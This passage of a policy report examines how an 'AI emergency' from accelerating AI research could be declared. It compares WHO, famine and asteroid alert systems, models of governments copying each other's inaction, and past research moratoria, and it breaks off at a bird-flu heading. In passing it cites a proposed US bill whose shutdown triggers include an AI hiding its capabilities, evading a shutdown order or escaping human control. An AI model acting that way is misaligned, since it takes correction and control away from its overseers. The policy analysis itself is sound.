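The United States rejected the new rules in July 2025. The health department and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the rules would let WHO "order global lockdowns". Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this "entirely untrue". The British health minister Dalton told Parliament that WHO's recommendations would be non-binding after either kind of declaration (*International Health Regulations amendments*, 2025). Italy also rejected the rules (9colonne, *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). So the country with most of the leading AI developers would not accept an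 international body that could declare a higher level of emergency, even though the declaration would not oblige it to do anything. An international monitor for AI would probably face the same objection.

### Famine thresholds

Famine analysts rely less on judgment. UN agencies, governments and aid groups share a system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, for rating areas from phase 1 (minimal hunger) to phase 5 (famine). An area is in famine if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

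The fixed thresholds make it harder for politicians to argue about whether a crisis is a famine, but because one threshold is a death rate, the classification comes only after many people have died. In a district of 100,000 people, a rate of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day is 20 deaths a day, or 600 a month. The UN declared famine in parts of Somalia in July 2011, after months of warnings from forecasters. A later study estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, and perhaps half of them had died before the declaration.

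Defenders of the system point out that phases 3 and 4 already call for urgent action, and that nobody was supposed to wait for phase 5 before helping. Analysts also publish projections, and in September 2022 they projected famine in two districts of Somalia. Aid increased, and the districts never met all three thresholds. But researchers estimated that Somalia still had about 43,000 more deaths than usual that year, none of them in a declared famine. A graded scale doesn't help much if donors and journalists pay attention only to the highest phase.

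Applying the thresholds also requires data, which the government concerned can often withhold. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the system in December 2024, just before analysts reported famine in five areas of the country. AI developers similarly control access to evidence about acceleration.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have the simplest rule. If an asteroid wider than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice. For asteroids wider than 50 meters that might hit within 50 years, space agencies also begin considering missions to deflect them. They recommend preparing on the ground only when the chance passes 10% and the possible impact is less than 20 years away.

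A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance passed 1% on January 27, 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its notice two days later. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18, then fell below 0.01% within a week.

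This is how asteroid risk estimates usually develop, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so it covers about 1% of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the risk rises to about 3%. Another round of observations will probably leave Earth off the line. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 asteroids given a 1% chance of impact will miss.

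The episode doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to trust in astronomers, although that is hard to prove. While the risk was rising, astronomers explained that it would most likely fall to zero. The observations were public, and they settled the question within weeks. The notice was also easy to act on, since that mainly meant pointing more telescopes at the asteroid. If the rule had required coastal cities to evacuate at 1%, people might have been much less forgiving.

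### Choosing a trigger for AI

An alarm that triggers a more disruptive response should require a higher probability of danger. Suppose that acting on a real danger from acceleration avoids a loss of 100. If an alarm only gives outside evaluators more access, and this causes a loss of 1, it is worth raising when the danger is 1% likely. A freeze on larger training runs that causes a loss of 10 is worth it at 10%, and a joint slowdown that causes a loss of 40 is worth it at 40%. If a system has only one alarm, and that alarm always triggers the slowdown, it shouldn't be raised until the danger is 40% likely, even though the other measures are worth taking at 1% and 10%.

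That is a good argument for several levels of alert, but only if each level calls for a different response. The United States introduced a color-coded terrorism alert in 2002. In nine years it never went below yellow, the middle of its five levels, and few people knew what to do when the color changed. Levels also make coordination harder, because developers who don't know at which level their rivals will slow down can all accept the warning and still keep racing. One level should therefore mean "slow down", as a pass-or-fail announcement would, and the levels below it should call for inspection and preparation.

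An automatic trigger would have prevented the delay over Ebola, when staff could put off an awkward decision by not convening the committee. But an AI developer, unlike an asteroid, can influence its own scores to stay under a limit. Measurements of AI acceleration are also much less settled than those of asteroid risk. METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, would have set off an automatic alarm at 1.5 with one set of models but not with another. A reasonable compromise is to require a committee to meet within days if a measure passes its limit, and to publish its decision and reasons, including any dissent.

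Attaching powers to a declaration makes it more useful but harder to obtain. WHO's recommendations were non-binding, so governments were free to wait in February 2020. But an official who knows that a declaration will stop a trillion-dollar industry will want more evidence before making one, and companies and governments will resist creating the power in the first place. Small obligations agreed beforehand may work better than sweeping powers that officials are afraid to use. Coordination depends most on whether each developer expects the others to respond, and a declaration with no agreed response gives developers little reason to expect that.

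Ending an emergency is harder for AI than for the other dangers. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless it renews them, and when the United States replaced its color-coded terrorism alerts in 2011, it gave every new alert an expiry date. Expiry dates make officials more willing to raise an alarm because they know they won't have to defend it forever. But an asteroid passes and an epidemic subsides, while AI that can speed up research will still be able to do so in three months. If the emergency ends only when acceleration falls, it may never end. It would make more sense to end it when safety measures have caught up, for example when evaluators can show that people can check the work of AI systems that do research. Someone would have to define that test before the emergency began, since afterward every developer would have an interest in an easy one.

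False alarms about AI will also be harder to recognize. In 2009 WHO declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza, which turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating. If AI developers slow down and no catastrophe follows, nobody will know whether the slowdown prevented one or was unnecessary. AI has no equivalent of the telescope observations that showed asteroid 2024 YR4 would not hit Earth. Supporters and opponents of the slowdown could both claim that events had proved them right, and the next alarm would be more controversial.

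### Who could declare an AI emergency

The most developed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to order this, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

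*House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists possible triggers that include an AI's efforts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of human control. Like the famine thresholds, the thresholds for deaths and damage are met only after harm has occurred, though they are set far lower. The other triggers could be met before anyone is hurt. None of the triggers measures acceleration, so a developer whose research was speeding up dangerously without any incident might not trigger the law.

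The fines are large but may not be enough to deter a developer. *Congress introduces AI kill switch bill after OpenAI cybersecurity incident* reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Ninety days of defiance would cost up to $1.8 billion, or about 0.12% of the $1.5 trillion stock market value that traders expected for Anthropic. A developer that thought three months could win the race might choose to pay, if fines were the only penalty. DW also points out that the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

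A proposal in Britain would allow the government to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. TechRound reports that operators would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. They would need monitoring and mitigation measures in place before resuming operations. Most proposals include less detail on how an emergency would end.

Some emergency powers already exist. Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel can send regulators a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that poses a specific risk across the EU. The European Commission can then investigate and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This arrangement is fairly close to an emergency committee, but it is aimed at models on the market, and much of the danger from acceleration comes from models that developers use internally. A US president can declare a national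 emergency without waiting for Congress. However, the law granting the broadest emergency economic powers covers threats that come largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to acceleration at an American company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a broader power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how developers use AI to improve AI. It would also let the government block internal training and use of frontier models, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the power but doubted that contested judgment calls could be avoided, because no one can currently assess these risks well. The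 history of WHO's committees suggests that Lifland is right, though a good process can still make officials reach a decision on time and explain it.

### Anthropic's threshold

The nearest thing to a declaration of an AI emergency so far came from a company, Anthropic. In an amendment to the filing for its stock market debut on November 10, 2026, it said that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

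Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the threshold, and Zinner (2026) explains how it works in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Either of two developments would meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to doing so. The second is an observed or expected AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress, if the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

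Anthropic based its filing on what it expected to happen. The day before, it had published a report saying that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

It makes sense to count expectations because a model's test scores show how fast research was going when the company was building it, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. In its original filing on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Famine analysts also count expectations when they project a famine before it has begun.

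But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. METR gave the forecast some support, as Lorica reports, by finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence was less clear on whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. METR thought they might have, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

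The way Anthropic made the announcement also limited its value as a public signal. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so rivals and governments had to read a long securities filing or hear about it from someone who had. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, which makes the determination more credible. But companies list risks in filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors may even have taken this one as good news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October version as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, which would make Anthropic's danger threshold a commercial milestone as well.

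Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. Under an earlier version of the policy it might have had to, because the company had promised to stop training a model that passed certain limits unless it was sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy now commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals on its own safety roadmap. These include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from employees and AI systems, and testing models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to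 following alone.

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic did announce a small slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company was delaying the training of its next model. Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward the legislation he was proposing, so it is unclear how much the threshold influenced them. Lifland's modeling suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

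The threshold bound nobody else, and there is little sign that it influenced anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in early December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, but OpenAI's leaders had been saying so since September. A rival could learn from the filing that Anthropic expected to go faster, but not what Anthropic would do if the rival slowed down.

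## Keeping governments from copying each other's inaction

A government that hears a warning about AI will probably check what other governments have done about it. If most have done nothing, it may conclude that they investigated and found little to worry about, when they may have been copying each other. Economists call it an information cascade when decision-makers copy earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence.

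### How two decisions can settle the rest

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is 51% likely to be better, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first one's tip was. It cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow the slight initial preference and also choose A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

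Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analyze a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. To apply it to AI, suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and each government has a private assessment that is right 70% of the time. Governments decide in turn whether to act or wait, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the assessments behind them. A government acts if it thinks the danger is more than 50% likely to be real, and flips a coin at exactly 50%.

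1. **The first government** follows its own assessment. Suppose it waits.
2. **The second government** also waits if its assessment is reassuring. If its assessment shows danger, the two assessments cancel out and it flips a coin. Suppose it waits.
3. **The third government** now waits even if its own assessment shows danger, because the two earlier decisions bring its estimate down to 43%.
4. **The fourth government** knows that the third would have waited in any case, so it learns nothing from that decision. It is in the same position as the third, and it waits too.

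Every later government does the same, even if all of their assessments show danger.

If the danger is real, the first two governments both act 59.5% of the time, both wait 19.5% of the time and disagree 21% of the time. After a disagreement, the third government is in the same position as the first. The governments therefore settle on waiting in about 25% of cases (19.5 of every 79). A government that used only its own assessment would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others hardly helps, however many others there are. If 21 governments shared their assessments and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

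By the same reasoning, if the danger isn't real, all the governments end up acting needlessly about 25% of the time. If they were all willing to act at 40%, they would wrongly wait in only 11% of dangerous cases but act needlessly in 38% of safe ones.

If the first government to decide is known to be slightly better informed than the rest, the second copies it immediately, and so does everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the later governments would be better off if the first were slightly less informed than they are, because the second would then use its own evidence. Other governments may assume that the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, knows more than they do.

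### Why one public finding can undo a cascade

No matter how many governments have waited, their decisions reflect the evidence of only the first two. Suppose fifty have waited when a monitor publicly reports danger, and everyone knows that its reports are right 70% of the time. A government whose own assessment also shows danger puts the probability of danger at 64% and acts. One with a reassuring assessment still waits, but each government's decision now depends on its own evidence again, so later governments can learn from it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, even a government with a reassuring assessment puts the probability at 56%, so they all act.

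Repeated public reports make the correct choice much more likely, even when each report is no more accurate than one private assessment. When private assessments are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the sequence reaches the correct choice 81% of the time without public reports. This rises to 86% with an average of one report per thousand decisions, and to 98% with ten. They also find that a very noisy report can leave some people worse off if it comes before anyone has decided, because the early decisions then reveal less. Once a cascade has started, however, everyone benefits from more public evidence.

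Governments are more likely to copy each other's inaction when their only options are to act or wait. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one. For example, a government that hires more AI inspectors without restricting anything shows others that it is somewhat worried.

### Other reasons governments might all wait

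Governments can behave alike without being in a cascade, and the remedy depends on the reason:

| Why each government waits | What might get it to act |
|---|---|
| It infers that the others have reassuring evidence (a cascade) | A credible public finding |
| It fears blame for acting alone and being wrong | A joint recommendation |
| Acting is worthwhile only if others act | Assurance about the others |
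| It hopes to learn from whoever goes first | A common deadline |
| It has its own reasons not to act | A change in its interests |

Fear of blame can make people copy one another even when they think the others are wrong. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this in 1990 with managers who want to look competent to their employers. A government that turns out to be wrong shares the blame if it waited along with everyone else, but takes all of it if it acted alone.

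When each party's payoff depends on what the others do, as in a joint slowdown, uniform behavior becomes harder to change as more parties adopt it. A public finding that would break a cascade may therefore have no effect on a coordination problem, because each government still expects the others to race.

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994), each player chooses when to act. The value of acting doesn't depend on what the others do, but their actions reveal what they know, so each player would like to wait and learn from somebody else's action.

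Lecture notes from Ohio State University include a two-state version that can be adapted to governments. Suppose acting costs 0.6 and avoids a loss of 1 if the danger is real. The danger is again 50% likely, assessments are right 70% of the time, and only governments whose assessments show danger consider acting. For them, acting immediately is worth 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1. Waiting a round reduces the value of acting by 10% but lets a government see what the others do. Waiting would be better if the others were certain to act now, but not if they were certain to wait, because there would be nothing to watch. In equilibrium, each government whose assessment shows danger therefore acts immediately with a probability of 78% when there are two governments and only 14% when there are ten.

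If nobody acts in the first round, everyone takes that as reassuring and nobody ever acts. When the danger is real, the chance of this is:

| Number of governments | If they can watch each other | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 36% | Less than 0.001% |

Ten governments watching one another are more likely to do nothing than one government on its own. Chamley and Gale find that, beyond some point, adding players only increases the number who delay, and that a slow start leads to either a surge of activity or a collapse. With many patient players, nearly all the mistakes are failures to act. Chamley and Gale also find that this herding can happen when players are able to respond to each other very quickly, but disappears when they must wait longer between decisions. Governments might therefore do better with fixed decision dates some time apart.

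### Evidence from students and from the pandemic

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory by having students guess which of two urns was in use. Each student privately drew a ball that pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, then announced a guess after hearing the earlier guesses. Students earned money only for guessing correctly, so they had no financial reason to agree. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible. In later experiments with longer lines of people, cascades often broke and formed again because some people trusted their own draw when, under the theory, they should have copied others.

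The experiment shows that people will copy others purely for information, but it can't show that governments do, since governments don't know how accurate each other's evidence is and have many other reasons to agree. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and again observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming. Someone who saw only the guesses might struggle to tell why people had copied. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with this by measuring people's beliefs as well as their choices, but governments rarely publish their private assessments.

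In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted measures such as closing schools and banning public events. Almost 80% adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although their health systems, populations and numbers of infections were very different. Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that other countries' actions strongly influenced governments' decisions. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but were more likely to follow nearby countries.

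This is good evidence that something besides local conditions mattered, but it doesn't establish a cascade. The researchers acknowledge that countries facing a similar problem may act at about the same time without copying. They tried to detect copying by checking whether governments followed their neighbors in particular, but neighbors also tend to catch infections from each other. Governments also all had access to an influential Imperial College study released on March 16. Even if they did copy, they may have done so to avoid blame for being slow. Any copying was also of action, whereas the worry with AI is that governments will copy inaction. The month of waiting after WHO declared an emergency is a closer parallel, but this study doesn't explain it.

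### What governments said about AI in 2026

Officials in Washington and Beijing could see much the same warnings. On September 8, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Chinese news report that covered the story two days later.

President Trump at first rejected the warnings. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this statement, made on September 14, was his third in three days against calls for safety regulation. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Newsday, 2026) reports that he blamed a conspiracy for efforts to limit AI. But by the end of the month he had signed an accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews, according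 to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The next day, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

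China's position changed too. In September, the Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that China had dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering" and argued that Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay did not call for slowing down, and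 that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

There is little sign that governments are copying each other's inaction. China announced plans for legislation without waiting for the United States to regulate. Britain was considering a power to shut down data centers, and the European Union could already investigate dangerous models. If the two largest AI powers had been waiting only because each found the other's inaction reassuring, METR's public finding on November 5 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled should have prompted them to act. Two weeks later, Trump still opposed robust regulation. This is a weak test, however, because much of METR's evidence was secret and its estimate was about the pace of progress at one company, not the danger to the public.

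Separate interests explain governments' inaction better than copying does. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that treating American technological primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose slowing down as strategically dangerous. Trump's condition about not falling behind China fits this reading. It also suggests a coordination problem, or possibly a prisoner's dilemma, since Trump was concerned about what China would do rather than what it knew. Beijing has its own worries about social order. Still, leaders don't always give their real reasons, and identifying a cascade would require knowing each government's private assessment.

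Governments with few AI experts seem more likely to fall into cascades because they have little evidence of their own. They would be unwise to follow Washington's public statements. Trump's position of September 14, for example, softened within about two weeks.

### Getting governments to judge for themselves

Banerjee found that people who don't yet know their place in line may all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Similarly, each government could give a neutral body its own estimate of the danger, with the evidence behind it, before any of them spoke publicly. The body would then publish all the estimates at once, which would also remove the reason to wait for others and the risk of being blamed for going first.

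The estimates have to come from separate evidence. If 21 governments all rely on the same report, and it is right 70% of the time, they will all agree and still be wrong 30% of the time. Experts from several governments would therefore need their own access to developers' data, not just one monitor's summary.

Governments should also publish their reasons, because others can't always infer the evidence from a decision alone. In the earlier example, suppose the third government waits but reveals that its assessment showed danger. A fourth government with a similar assessment would then put the probability of danger at 64% instead of 43%, and would act. A government that wants its rivals to slow down might exaggerate the danger, so others would need enough detail to check its work.

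If governments have to speak in turn, the best-informed should go last. Bikhchandani and colleagues see the appeal of this order but doubt it would arise by itself. A summit chair could arrange it by calling on smaller countries before the United States and China.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment. They commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organizations. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarizes the scientific evidence without recommending policies, so governments can accept its account of the danger while disagreeing about what to do.

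Every government can read the same evidence in the Safety Report, so none needs to guess from another's silence whether AI is dangerous. But the report relies mostly on published research, so it leaves out much of what developers and governments know privately. It may also lag well behind events, even with shorter updates between editions. The 2026 edition came out before Claude Mythos Preview and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

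The Safety Report would do more to prevent cascades if each country's nominee submitted a separate estimate of the danger before drafting began, and the final text included every estimate with the reasons for it. The United States, which according to TIME declined to back the 2026 edition, could then contribute an estimate without endorsing anyone else's.

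## What past research moratoria show about pausing under uncertainty

Since 1939, scientists have several times tried to stop or hide their own work because they thought it might be dangerous, usually before it had harmed anyone. Some of these moratoria (agreed temporary halts) held and others failed. For each one, it helps to ask what people knew, who had to agree, how they could tell others had agreed, what ended the halt and what it achieved.

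### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether this happened, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted it. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Fermi answered Szilard's suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" In reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he thought the conservative course was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions, while Fermi thought it was to play down the possibility.

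The letters between Frédéric Joliot and Szilard show how the plan for secrecy reached Paris, where Joliot led a rival team. Szilard wrote on February 2 that some physicists were discussing whether to withhold papers, and that a cable might follow. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about Columbia's work on fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

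Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers, and on March 31 the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear they could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

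Protecting credit for discoveries meant researchers had less to lose by joining a moratorium. In the two-developer example, similar protection would reduce both the loss from falling behind and the gain from pulling ahead. Halving them, to 0.5 and 0.2, would lower the switching threshold from 0.7 to 0.35.

Joliot's team called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar results. Szilard replied that those results concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot published anyway. On April 19 he explained that he agreed in principle with an understanding, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. Anthropic attached much the same condition to its offer to pause in 2026.

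On this account, Joliot lacked assurance that others would keep to the pact. Weart adds that the French could hardly believe everyone would honor an unprecedented agreement when its only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written. But Joliot also believed in open science and needed to raise money to develop nuclear power, which would be easier if his team published first. He might have refused even with better assurance.

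The new French paper estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Secrecy worked better a year later. In spring 1940, Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but agreed when Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, asked too. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the German project had other problems.

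In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a major step toward plutonium without realizing that it mattered for a bomb. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, physicists were censoring all American fission research, although the United States was still neutral. Because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few editors, Breit did not need to persuade every laboratory.

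However, these physicists stopped publishing but kept working. They kept their lead while denying information to others, whereas an AI developer that slows down gives up some of its lead. Their silence also alerted people in the Soviet Union. Georgii Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet project. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that a Soviet intelligence officer had noticed the same silence and told agents abroad to investigate.

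Flerov's letter was probably not decisive. Shamberg says it was not, and a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books points out that spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Flerov's inference was correct, but AI developers could make a similar one and be wrong. If a rival stops publishing as part of a slowdown, outsiders may think it is hiding a breakthrough.

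### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how Berg's colleague Robert Pollack telephoned him in alarm. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then dropped the experiment. By 1973, other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. Techniques for making recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different sources, were spreading faster than anyone could assess the danger.

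In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as some bacterial DNA. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and an international meeting early the next year would take up the question.

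The Berg letter avoided most of the weaknesses of Szilard's plan. Berg and his colleagues published it in *Science*, so researchers knew that their rivals had seen it too. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, leaders in the field who were giving up experiments of their own. The field's small size and frequent meetings also helped. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts a 1971 discussion in Sicily where about 80 people, including Berg, drank beer and argued about genetic engineering until midnight.

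According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but the moratorium was "universally observed". It may have held among scientists who published their work, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so there was no way to know what the others were doing. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret program to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

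In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, with 16 journalists watching. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes taking responsibility there as a speech act made in front of witnesses, which also describes well how a promise becomes common knowledge. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules. By then James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, opposed the pause. The moratorium had lasted seven months and might have been difficult to sustain for much longer.

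In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required more secure laboratories, weaker bacteria or both for riskier experiments. At one containment level, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists therefore knew what precautions a riskier experiment required, and others could test whether the bacteria were weak enough.

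NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed them voluntarily. NIH relaxed many of the rules as experience accumulated. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk now appeared to have been right.

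This doesn't make the moratorium a mistake, because nobody could be sure of the answer in 1974 and putting off a few types of experiment for seven months did little harm. Some scientists did see a downside to caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

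### What Asilomar left out

The organizers of Asilomar made agreement easier by avoiding the most divisive subjects. Cobb reports that David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological warfare, although he thought the technology might be the most potent ever for that purpose. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organizers left this out because participants disagreed about whether it would infringe on freedom of inquiry. Participants agreed instead that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

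The public was also largely absent. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Nobody from Science for the People, a group critical of genetic engineering, attended. One member, Jonathan King, said that having a single left-wing critic among 150 people would have been a set-up. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarizes Shobita Parthasarathy's argument that the conference may have made scientists less able to consider the concerns of people around the world.

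According to *Taking responsibility* (2025), Asilomar's most lasting influence was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than its particular rules. Self-government was fairly well suited to laboratory accidents, because researchers and their neighbors would be among the first victims, but not to weapons, because the people most likely to misuse the technology had not been invited and would not have followed the rules.

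### Bird flu, 2012–13

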